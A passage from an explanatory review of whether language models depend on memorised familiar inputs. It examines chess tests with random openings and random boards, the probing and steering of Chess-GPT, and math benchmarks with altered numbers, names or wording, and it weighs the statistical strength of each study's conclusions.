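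Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* describes another possibility. The model was trained to predict the moves people would play, good or bad, rather than to win. Players who begin with 20 senseless moves are probably not very good, so an accurate prediction of their later moves would include more bad ones. The model might therefore be able to play better than it does after a random opening.

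Karvonen first looked inside the network for information about the players' strength. As the model reads a game, each of its layers produces a list of 512 numbers. Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 using these numbers. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen applied it to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4 percent as played by weak players.

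That result fits the explanation but can't establish it. The probe was trained on turns 25 to 35 of real games, so games with random openings were also unfamiliar to it. It could output only *weak* or *strong*, so its output for a game that resembled neither might mean little. A better test is to change the information about strength and see whether the model's play changes.

Karvonen did this by averaging the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction $v$ that represents the difference between them. During play, Karvonen added a small multiple of this direction to the internal numbers $x$ in several layers,

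$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A value that is too large makes the model produce illegal moves or meaningless text. The training stays the same and the model learns no new chess. Subtracting the direction should make it play worse.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
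| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger model's performance fell 52.9 points with the random opening, and adding the direction recovered 26.5 of them, or about half. The direction also helped slightly from the normal start, so with it added in both conditions, the difference is 29.1 points, 45 percent less than before. By either measure, a good part of the drop did not come from missing chess skill, because the model already had the skill that the direction recovered.

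The other half has no clear explanation. Karvonen writes that the model may be worse at games unlike those in its training set, or that adding a single direction to the network may have been too crude a method to bring out all its ability. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, but a direction taken from the probe instead of the averages gave nearly the same win rate, 42.2 percent, so the main result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of direction.

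Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, has raised the same concern about tests in which language models play against random opponents. Random moves make a game unfamiliar, but they also change what kind of player the text seems to describe. How much this matters depends on the training games. If a model had learned from many games in which a strong program beat an opponent that moved at random, the opponent's bad moves would not be a reason to predict bad replies.

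The fall could instead have come from the positions themselves. Twenty random moves can easily cost one side a queen, and a player who starts a queen down will often lose however well it plays. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the starts are so lopsided that they decide the game, half of them in each player's favour. If a player wins a share $w$ of games from balanced starts, its overall win rate becomes

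$$\frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)w.$$

Lopsided starting positions that favour each side equally often move every win rate towards 50 percent. They could reduce the larger model's 69.6 percent to somewhere above 50, but not to 16.7, and they would leave the smaller model's 49.6 percent almost unchanged. Lopsided starts could explain the results only if they favoured Stockfish far more often than the model.

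The natural control is to give the same kind of random opening to two players whose strength doesn't depend on familiar positions. Karvonen did this with Stockfish at a reader's suggestion and reported the results in a comment under the name karvonenadam. Level 2 won 81.2 percent of games against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9 percent after 40. Level 15's win rate against level 9 rose from 65.5 percent from the normal start to 72.8 percent after 20 random moves. Each figure comes from 5,000 games and has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

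Random openings therefore don't generally ruin the stronger player's results. But the stronger engine always had White, which may have helped it after a random opening. Both players in the control could also search. A fuller control would reverse the colours, use only random openings that Stockfish rates as about equal, and include human players, who can't search like an engine but have no reason to imitate a weak player.

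### Illegal moves after random openings

Imitation of weak players can't explain illegal moves, because even weak players on Lichess make only legal ones. If random openings lead a model to make more illegal moves, the increase must have another cause. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, provide a way to check this. They trained an 86-million-parameter model on the same 16 million Lichess games, again to predict how each game continues from the moves so far.

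The researchers started 1,000 games from openings in the training set and 1,000 each from random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves. When the opponent kept choosing legal moves at random, the model made at least one illegal move in 11 percent of games with familiar openings. This rose to 24, 36 and 50 percent after random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, respectively. When the opponent instead chose moves likely to cause an error, the model made one in about 39 percent of games with familiar openings and in 86 percent of games with 60-move random openings.

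Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had not learned the true rules of the game. The results at least show that it can lose track of the board or misapply a rule in positions unlike those it trained on. It would not have learned these errors from weak human players in its training set. Similar errors may account for some of the lost strength that Karvonen's intervention failed to restore, although Karvonen used different models and the added direction changed how they played.

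The choice of opponent also made a large difference. When Balogh and Jelasity chose the opponent's moves from the model's own predictions, the model made an illegal move in 29 percent of games with familiar openings and in 20 percent of games that began with 20 random moves. The figure rose above 29 percent only after 60 random moves, when it reached 35 percent. A random opening did less harm if the game then returned to more familiar play.

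Random positions may also be inherently harder to follow. Balogh and Jelasity trained another model on 10 million games of entirely random moves. Although its training matched this kind of play, it still made an illegal move in 67 percent of games against a random opponent. The comparison with the Lichess model is rough, because this model had fewer training games and started from different openings. But the result suggests that unfamiliarity is not the only reason for errors in random positions, and that a model trained on ordinary games would probably make more mistakes there even if it had learned the rules equally well.

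Imitation of weak players can't explain the drops in performance that Ruoss and Mészáros and their colleagues found. Their models learned Stockfish's evaluations for every position, including those from games between weak players, and don't receive the earlier moves as input. For a model trained on human games, a tester could distinguish imitation of weak players from dependence on familiar positions by using unusual openings that strong players or engines have played well. The model's win rate should still fall after these openings if it depends on familiar positions, but not if it was only imitating weak players.

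## General language models on randomized chess positions

Outsiders cannot check whether a chess position was in a commercial language model's training data, so they must estimate how familiar it is. Pleiss and colleagues did this with a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They assumed that positions occurring thousands of times in the database also appear often in language models' training text.

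The researchers simulated 50 games with reasonable moves and looked up every position in a database to see where recall could help. Early positions were usually in the database, but the share found there dropped quickly and was lowest around move 30. It rose again in some late endgames, where so few pieces remain that published tables list every possible position.

### Three sets of 500 positions

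The *openings* each occur at least 1,000 times in the database. The *random-play positions* result from 20 random half-moves (ten by each side) and do not appear in the database. The *random boards* have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, subject to a few rules, such as that the side waiting to move is not in check.

Each model received a position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and had to answer with its best move and a reason of at most three sentences. The researchers used Stockfish to measure the move's centipawn loss, which they capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the same as allowing checkmate. The table gives the average loss for three language models and for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on a neural network. Some of the GPT-5 and Leela figures were calculated from the averages and percentage changes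 in the paper.

| Player | Openings | Random play | Random boards | Random boards ÷ openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 | 16 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.7 | 72 | 298.8 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 | 24 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3.9 | 18 | 53.7 | 14 |

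Illegal moves followed the same pattern. Gemini's rate rose from 0.2 percent in the openings to 8.2 percent after random play and 51.6 percent on random boards. Claude's rose from 2.2 to 17.0 and then 72.0 percent. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves after random play and about 12 percent on random boards.

Because of the penalty, the average loss mixes two abilities. If a share $q$ of the moves is illegal and the legal ones lose $L_{\text{legal}}$ on average, then

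$$L = 1000\,q + (1-q)\,L_{\text{legal}}.$$

On random boards, illegal moves account for 516 of Gemini's 729 points, and its legal moves lost about 440 on average. The penalty for illegal moves also explains why GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all lost more than a program that picks legal moves at random, except for GPT-5 in the openings. The random program gets a list of legal moves, so it is never penalized.

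Pleiss and colleagues therefore also compared legal moves only. In the openings, the average loss for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was about a quarter of the random program's, but on random boards none of the three GPT models did better than the random program. However, GPT-5's average on random boards includes only the positions where it found a legal move, while the random program's covers all 500.

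### Kings in check

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence. The rules are the same on every board, so a player who knows them may need more time in a strange position but shouldn't break them more often. People who had to spot double checks in unfamiliar notation were slower but made no more mistakes, although they worked with much smaller boards.

The side to move was in check on 54 percent of the random boards, compared with 3.4 percent of the random-play positions and 0.4 percent of the openings. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and the player must reply with a move that ends the attack. This requirement rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal.

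In one of the paper's examples, White is in check but has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight. Both moves are illegal because they leave the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made a legal capture, but the capture gave up a winning position and lost 992 centipawns. The right move was to step aside with the king.

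With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9 percent of the random boards where it was in check and apparently on 0.9 percent of the others. That is about 59 illegal moves in 270 positions and 2 in 230, consistent with its overall rate of 12 percent. If it had been in check on only 0.4 percent of the random boards, as in the openings, its overall rate would have been about 1 percent.

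Unfamiliarity may still make checks harder to answer. In the random-play positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning faced 17 checks and answered all of them legally. At its failure rate on the random boards, it would be expected to make about four illegal moves, and the chance of making none would be about 1.5 percent. Checks on random boards may also be harder for other reasons, such as two pieces attacking the king at once. Checks from ordinary games would help separate these explanations, but the openings contain only two.

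Pleiss and colleagues reply that illegal moves become more common even when the player is not in check. In those positions, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 percent after random play to 51.7 percent on random boards. They also argue that finding a legal move is a fixed procedure that doesn't get harder on random boards. This argument is less convincing, since a player in check has to rule out many more moves, and models in their own data fail much more often when in check.

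Random-play positions are a better test of whether unfamiliarity leads to illegal moves. They have nearly as many pieces as the openings, slightly more legal moves on average, and few checks. Gemini made 41 illegal moves in these 500 positions. Even if it made one in each of the 17 positions where it was in check, it made 24 in the other 483, or 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the openings. By the same reasoning, Claude's rate outside check was at least 14 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the openings. These results still support the conclusion that the models, with little or no reasoning, follow the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions. The models could be making poor moves after random play because they imitate weak players, but that would not explain illegal moves.

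### Harder positions and larger losses

The fall in move quality is harder to interpret. Leela's average loss rose 14-fold, from 3.9 in the openings to 53.7 on random boards, close to the 16-fold rise for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela learned by playing against itself and had two seconds per position to search ahead. Since a strong engine's errors grew this much, the random boards are probably harder, or at least errors on them do more damage.

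Leela isn't a clean control, though, because its network was also trained on games and may depend on familiar positions. It made no illegal moves, but this shows little because engines of this type take the legal moves from a program that encodes the rules.

Whether the language models did worse than Leela's results would predict depends on whether the increase in loss is measured in centipawns or as a ratio. In centipawns, Leela's loss rose by 50, GPT-5's by 287 with moderate reasoning, and Gemini's by 715. As a ratio, GPT-5's increase with minimal reasoning is hardly larger than Leela's, while Gemini's is almost four times as large. A ratio also makes a model look better if it already plays badly on familiar positions. GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in most of the openings too, so its loss on random boards was only about 1.5 times its loss in the openings. By the paper's measure of the generalization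 gap, GPT-3.5 would generalize best, although Pleiss and colleagues warn that the measure is meaningless for a model that plays no better than random on familiar positions.

Random boards can also inflate the loss because one side often has much more material than the other. In the openings, both sides have almost exactly 39 pawns' worth of pieces. On random boards, each side has about 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the two sides vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.7 pawns, which is more than the value of a rook.

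A centipawn matters much less when one side is already winning. Lichess converts an evaluation of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance with

$$W = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}\ \text{percent}.$$

A mistake that takes a player from an even position to 300 centipawns behind lowers the chance of winning from 50 to about 25 percent. A mistake that takes a player from 900 centipawns ahead to 600 ahead also counts as a loss of 300, but it lowers the chance of winning only from about 96 to 90 percent. Pleiss and colleagues expect such differences to average out over 500 positions. Averaging removes chance variation between boards, but not a bias that affects random boards as a group.

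They also point out that a very unfamiliar position can't look like ordinary chess, because its unusual structure is what makes it unfamiliar. They therefore claim only that familiarity and performance are associated, and describe the results on move quality as consistent with new positions simply being harder. Nobody has tested people on these boards, so it is also unknown how much worse a person's moves would become. The evidence shows that the models choose much worse moves on random boards, but not how much of the decline comes from being unable to rely on memory.

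### Cut-off answers and text format

Claude's 72 percent results partly from how the researchers ran the test. Anthropic's interface requires a maximum answer length, which the researchers set to 1,024 tokens. Claude reached this limit on 200 of the 500 random boards, one random-play position and no openings. In all these answers, it had started to analyse the position in prose, although the instructions asked for only a short structured answer. The researchers counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it didn't contain a legal move.

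They defend this scoring by noting that Claude had broken the instructions and that its complete answers with a legal move had a median length of only 119 tokens. But an answer in the wrong format is not an illegal chess move. Leaving out the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards to 54.3 percent. The omitted boards may have been unusually difficult, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Even if every cut-off answer would have ended in a legal move, Claude would still have made about 163 illegal moves on 500 boards, or 33 percent. The increase from 2.2 percent in the openings is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

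The text description of the board might also cause errors, because a common opening may break into familiar tokens while a random board breaks into unusual ones. A model could then misread the board before it applies any rule. Pleiss and colleagues respond that dependence on familiar text is itself a failure to generalize. That response is reasonable if the question is whether a model can be trusted on new inputs, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of chess. They found the same overall pattern with a second notation for the models' moves, but did not test a second way of describing the board.

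Other tests measure how well a model reads the board separately from how well it plays. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, using boards from games between language models. Several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did this almost perfectly. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) has separate tasks for listing the pieces, detecting a check and listing the legal moves. Running those three tasks on Pleiss and colleagues' random boards would show whether a model that makes an illegal move has misread the board, missed the check or failed to find a way out of it.

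### The effect of reasoning

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77 percent in the openings, 85 percent after random play and 65 percent on random boards. The model also wrote more when the position was less familiar, averaging about 3,400 tokens for an opening, 11,800 after random play and 17,000 on a random board.

Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens. Per 1,000 tokens, the improvement was 22.5 percent in the openings, 7.2 percent after random play and 3.8 percent on random boards. They conclude that reasoning currently mainly amplifies memorization.

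The calculation can't support that conclusion. No improvement can exceed 100 percent, so with 17,000 tokens the highest possible result is about 5.9 percent per 1,000 tokens. GPT-5 would have scored far below its result for the openings even if reasoning had made its play on random boards perfect. Much of the decline comes from dividing by a larger number of tokens. Harder problems would need more tokens even for a player with no memory of chess.

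In absolute terms, the order is reversed, since reasoning reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns per 1,000 tokens in the openings and about 32 on random boards. This comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-5 already played the openings well and had little room to improve. Raising the reasoning effort in steps to see where the loss on random boards stops falling would be more informative, but the study includes only two settings.

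Reasoning helped a great deal in unfamiliar positions but did not close the gap with familiar ones. On random boards, it reduced GPT-5's illegal moves from roughly two thirds of its answers to about an eighth. Its legal moves still lost around 200 centipawns on average, far more than in the openings, though that figure is hard to judge because the random boards are lopsided.

The choice of reasoning setting also affects the paper's claim that progress is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss fell by 70 percent in the openings but only 6 percent on random boards. With moderate reasoning, it fell by about 67 percent on random boards. The 6 percent figure suits Pleiss and colleagues' aim of comparing models without much reasoning, but it leaves out one of the main ways in which language models have improved.

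### Whole games and newer models

In a whole game, a model has to keep finding legal moves as the position changes. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Random moves soon take the game away from known openings, and there is no fixed set of positions to memorize. At each turn, the model could request the current board and a list of legal moves, so it did not need to work out the rules itself.

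Reasoning models won 45 percent of their games on average, and models without reasoning won 0.7 percent. The models without reasoning lost 72 percent of their games because they failed to choose a valid action in time. GPT-4o avoided such errors but drew 90 percent of its games and won 3 percent, mostly because it couldn't checkmate a random opponent within the 100-move limit. A list of legal moves can therefore prevent rule-breaking without producing sensible play. Against a chess engine set to different strengths, the reasoning model o3 at low effort reached an estimated Elo rating of 758, on a scale based on the website Chess.com. There were no matching games from familiar positions for comparison, so the results measure playing strength but not how much of it depends on memory.

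Stronger models have appeared since. Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter of benchmark results, reported in April 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the *LLM Chess* leaderboard with a score of 1,511, ahead of GPT-5 with medium reasoning at 1,087.

Another leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes the newest models that Pleiss and colleagues tested, with and without substantial reasoning. It estimates ratings from games against engines and other language models. The table shows its figures from November 2026, with the number of games in brackets.

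| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 201 (214) | 1,085 (22) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 (20) | 1,866 (27) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (9) | 1,174 (5) |

The leaderboard sets the rating of a player that moves at random to 400. At the low settings, all three models rank below that player, even in games from the normal start. They can do so because a model gets only one retry after an illegal move and forfeits the game if the retry is also illegal, according to chessbenchllm. Some of these ratings are based on very few games, and the 95 percent interval for Claude with medium reasoning runs from 551 to 1,798. The difference between the columns is still large enough to matter. Most of Pleiss and colleagues' results come from settings at which the models can't reliably finish an ordinary game. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 51.6 percent illegal moves on random boards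 is therefore weak evidence of how it would play with medium reasoning, which Pleiss and colleagues did not test.

Chess ability also varies between versions of the same model. The highest-rated model without reasoning on this leaderboard is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, which is rated 1,643 and makes a legal move on its first attempt 99.6 percent of the time. The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated −500 and does so 47.8 percent of the time. Pleiss and colleagues tested the chat version, so its failure in common openings doesn't show what other models of that generation could do.

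Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning leads the leaderboard with a rating of 2,243 after 13 games, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning is at 1,996 after 61 games. A year earlier, none of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested could beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur, which has a rating of 1,628 on this leaderboard. The newer models play ordinary chess much better, but the leaderboard games start from the normal position, so they don't measure how often the same models would make illegal moves from a randomized one.

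Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) comes closer to a test on new positions. A program plays six random moves for each side, lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength, and then looks for positions with a single best move that Stockfish missed. The 100 puzzles appear nowhere else, although they look more like ordinary chess than Pleiss and colleagues' random boards. Models have improved quickly on them. In December 2025, the best model solved less than 40 percent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

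Epoch AI also tested people. Five players with ratings between 1700 and 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles, spending a few minutes on each. The two best solved 75 percent, and the average was about 57 percent. Their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, since AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them. With that adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 59 percent on the same puzzles, close to the human average. The comparison is rough because, with 20 puzzles per person, each player's score has a margin of error of around 20 points. It also includes no familiar positions, so it doesn't show whether people or models depend more on memory.

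Chess960 could provide a better comparison between familiar and unfamiliar positions because both sides start with all their pieces, neither king is in check, and people and engines already play it. Published Chess960 results for language models seem to come from models trained specifically on board games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one on text descriptions of positions from chess, Chess960 and two other games. They report that it reliably keeps track of the board and makes legal moves. This suggests that a language model can learn to follow the rules on shuffled boards if it trains on them, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar starts, since the training included Chess960.

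A tester could give general models Chess960 positions from several moves into a game, because almost any pawn move is legal at the start. Stockfish could play the opening moves for both sides, as it did in Mészáros and colleagues' tournament, and do the same from the ordinary setup. The tester could then match the two sets of positions by material, number of legal moves and the gap between the best and second-best moves, which Barthelemy used to measure difficulty. If a model still made more illegal moves in the Chess960 set, checks and missing pieces could not explain the difference.

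## Mathematics and logic problems with changed numbers or wording

A mathematics problem is easier to vary fairly than a chess position because a tester can change the numbers, keep the method the same and calculate the new answer exactly. But as with chess, testers seldom know what the models trained on.

### How a word problem becomes a template

Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then gets a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 14.

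A template replaces the numbers with variables $x$, $y$, $z$ and $t$, and the answer with a formula:

$$\text{balls} = t - (x + y + z).$$

People's names can vary freely, but the numbers have to produce a sensible answer. If a program drew all four numbers independently, it might give the child 50 blocks and 20 stuffed animals out of a total of 62 toys, which would make the number of balls negative. A simple remedy is to draw $x$, $y$, $z$ and the answer, then add them up to get the total, so that the answer is always a positive whole number.

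The ranges from which the new numbers are drawn also affect how hard the arithmetic is. In the best-known template for this problem, the numbers of blocks, animals and rings each run from 5 to 100, and the number of balls from 85 to 200. A typical draw is 67 blocks, 48 animals, 86 rings and 340 toys in total. The method is unchanged, but the solver now has to work out 67 + 48 = 115, 115 + 86 = 201 and 340 − 201 = 139. Desi Ivanova and colleagues point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that this template cannot produce the original problem, because 14 balls and 62 toys are both outside the ranges.

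They estimated how much the larger numbers would lower the accuracy of two small models if the models understood the problem perfectly. They first measured how often each model got plain additions right, then calculated its chance of getting all three steps right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6 percent with ranges close to the original numbers and 82.1 percent with the template's ranges. For Llama 3 8B, it was 99.0 and 98.2 percent. The template's larger numbers can therefore make a problem clearly harder for one model but only slightly harder for another.

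Tighter constraints avoid this problem but can make every variant solvable by a shortcut or a memorized answer. In the original version of one problem templated by Yao and colleagues, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the task is to find how far from the first city they meet. In the variants, the first speed can be any even number from 10 to 20, and the second is 30 minus the first. The cyclists therefore always meet after an hour and a half, and the answer is always a whole number, but a system can solve every variant by multiplying the first speed by 1.5. In another of their templates, the slopes of two lines vary but the angle between them is always 45 degrees, so a model that has memorized "45" passes every time.

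The wording can also go wrong, especially when a program rewrites the problem. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, give the example of Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Their program changes 48 to 30 and the divisor from 2 to 5, which makes the answer 36. "Half as many" must then become "a fifth as many", because "5 clips in May" would make the answer 35. After strict checks, they kept only 732 rewritten problems out of 1,885 from GSM8K.

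### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

By 2024, the best models solved more than 90 percent of the problems in GSM8K, which had been on the web for years. Two projects tried to measure how much of this success came from memory.

The first was GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the set to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps and how many people could solve the problems. The worst models scored about 8 percent lower on the new problems, and some model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that those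 models had partly memorized GSM8K, because if the new problems were only harder, the drops would not be expected to increase with familiarity with the old text. Even these models solved most of the new problems that their GSM8K scores would predict.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates instead. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which made 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, most of them small. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 74 percent on the originals and about 69 to 81 percent on the varied tests. GPT-4o scored 95 percent on the originals and about 91 to 98 percent on the varied tests. Most models did somewhat better on the originals than on a typical varied test. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation and concluded that language models do not carry out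 formal reasoning.

Another version of the problems adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Scores on this version fell by as much as 65 percent.

### Which of the drops survive

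Chance alone would produce much of the variation between the 50 tests. If a model solves 74 percent of questions, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so its scores could easily range from 65 to 83 percent, which is a wider range than Llama's actual scores covered.

Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model's average drop was statistically significant. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the varied problems (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral 7B), and one, the basic version of Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference. With 25 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one false positive. They also looked for a common trend in sets of seven models from different families. The evidence for a general drop was borderline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest model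 of each family and 0.078 for the smallest.

Their test could miss real drops because they had only each model's totals and couldn't match each variant to its original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and used a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty. They found significant changes in eight models' scores. One was Phi-3.5-mini, whose drop from 88.0 to 82.1 percent in the original study had not been significant in the earlier analysis. But they also found that the numbers in the varied problems are systematically larger than in the originals. After they accounted for this, the effect remained significant for only about half of the eight models.

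The format of the prompt also mattered. Each question followed eight solved examples, and the researchers tried four other ways of writing those solutions, including as computer code. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of these formats. A test with only 100 templates does not prove that the drop had disappeared, but memorized answers should not depend much on how the solutions to other problems are written.

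The drop in scores from adding irrelevant clauses is much more robust. All 25 models did significantly worse, and all seven models in each of Ivanova and colleagues' sets scored lower. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, seven falls out of seven would happen once in 128 times. The meaning of the drop is less clear. A pupil might reasonably think that a teacher who mentions five small kiwis wants them left out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new test of recent models. When its author removed the clauses that might affect the calculation, most of the effect disappeared.

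Two findings from *GSM-Symbolic* are statistically supported. New numbers had a modest effect on a few small models, and added clauses had a large effect, though much of it may be due to ambiguity. Neither finding is strong evidence that language models in general had memorized GSM8K.

### Competition problems with new numbers

School problems have become too easy to test strong models well, so later tests use competition problems. Yao and colleagues wrote templates for problems from the AIME and the AMC, an easier American contest, and gave 13 models up to five variants of each problem. The table shows some of the average scores, in percent.

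| Model | AMC 2023, original | AMC 2023, varied | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 81.5 | 75.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 87.0 |

Size alone does not explain how far a model's score fell. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 14 points on the AMC, while Skywork, a model of the same size with further training, lost only 2. The strongest models lost almost nothing on the AMC and about 6 points on AIME 2025.

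If memorization caused those losses, scores should fall more on older problems, which have circulated for longer. But the four largest models lost an average of 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. Cheng and colleagues' rewrites produced a larger drop for 2024 than for 2025. Each year has only 30 problems, so either result could be due to chance or to how well the new numbers suited the problems. Yao and colleagues also could not vary every problem. Their question counts suggest that six of the 30 problems from 2024 stayed unchanged in the varied test, which would make that year's drop smaller.

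For *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students, and wrote programs that vary 100 of them. All 19 models they tested did worse on the variants, ten of them by more than the confidence intervals allow for. For the best model, o1-preview, the paper gives a relative drop of 46.8 percent in its abstract but 17 percent in its results section. For GPT-4o the drop was 36 percent.

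In 63 of the 100 variants, only the variable names and wording change, so a memorized answer would still be correct. Separate scores for the other 37, which have new numbers, would be more informative. The confidence intervals come from five draws of the same 100 problems, so they don't account for the choice of problems.

### Putnam problems with new names or a new setting

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025), the largest study of this kind, tests the two changes separately. It uses five variants of each of 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four only rename the variables. In the formula $V = \frac{5}{3}\pi r^2 h$, for example, the variables can get descriptive names such as "radius", unrelated ones such as "monument", misleading ones, or strings of random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan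 of the proof, whereas the original method fails on the harder variants in MATH-Perturb.

| Model | Original | Random letters as names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

On average across all 18 models, new names lowered scores by 1 to 3 points, depending on the kind of name, and a new setting lowered them by about 10. Stronger models did not lose fewer points. The score of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 57 to 33 percent on a sample of 76 problems.

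A new setting can also make a problem harder. In the researchers' example, the original problem asks for the best shape of a buoy made of two cones, and the answer is the neat ratio $\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$. The variant has one cone, and its answer is the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552. The steps are the same, but a solver can no longer treat an untidy result as a sign of a mistake, because the correct answer is untidy too.

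To check for this, Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair, without telling it which problem was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 487 variants harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. The average drop on those 537 was only 3.4 points, just above the 2.0 points for the most damaging change of names. This implies a drop of about 17 points on the other 514. Most of the loss from new settings therefore occurred on variants that were probably harder than the originals, though scores also fell slightly on those that probably weren't.

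The study also shows how unreliable a single answer is. With descriptive names, which should if anything make a problem easier to read, the models failed 30 percent of the problems they had solved in the original form. Their overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so they must have solved almost as many problems they had previously failed. Most of that 30 percent is therefore ordinary inconsistency. With new settings, the models failed 57 percent of the problems they had originally solved, which is less alarming when compared with the 30 percent.

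Memory may not be the main cause of the remaining loss either. According to Hao and colleagues, most of the pre-2017 problems come from books that exist only as scans, and few models are likely to have trained on accurate copies. They attribute the losses to trouble carrying a plan over to a new setting. They report that giving models the start of an expert's solution helped significantly when the names were changed, but not when the setting was changed.

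### Scrambled text with the same numbers

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. It used 13 reversible changes, such as reversing the letters of each word, mixing two problems word by word, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. For most changes, the prompt explained how to undo them.

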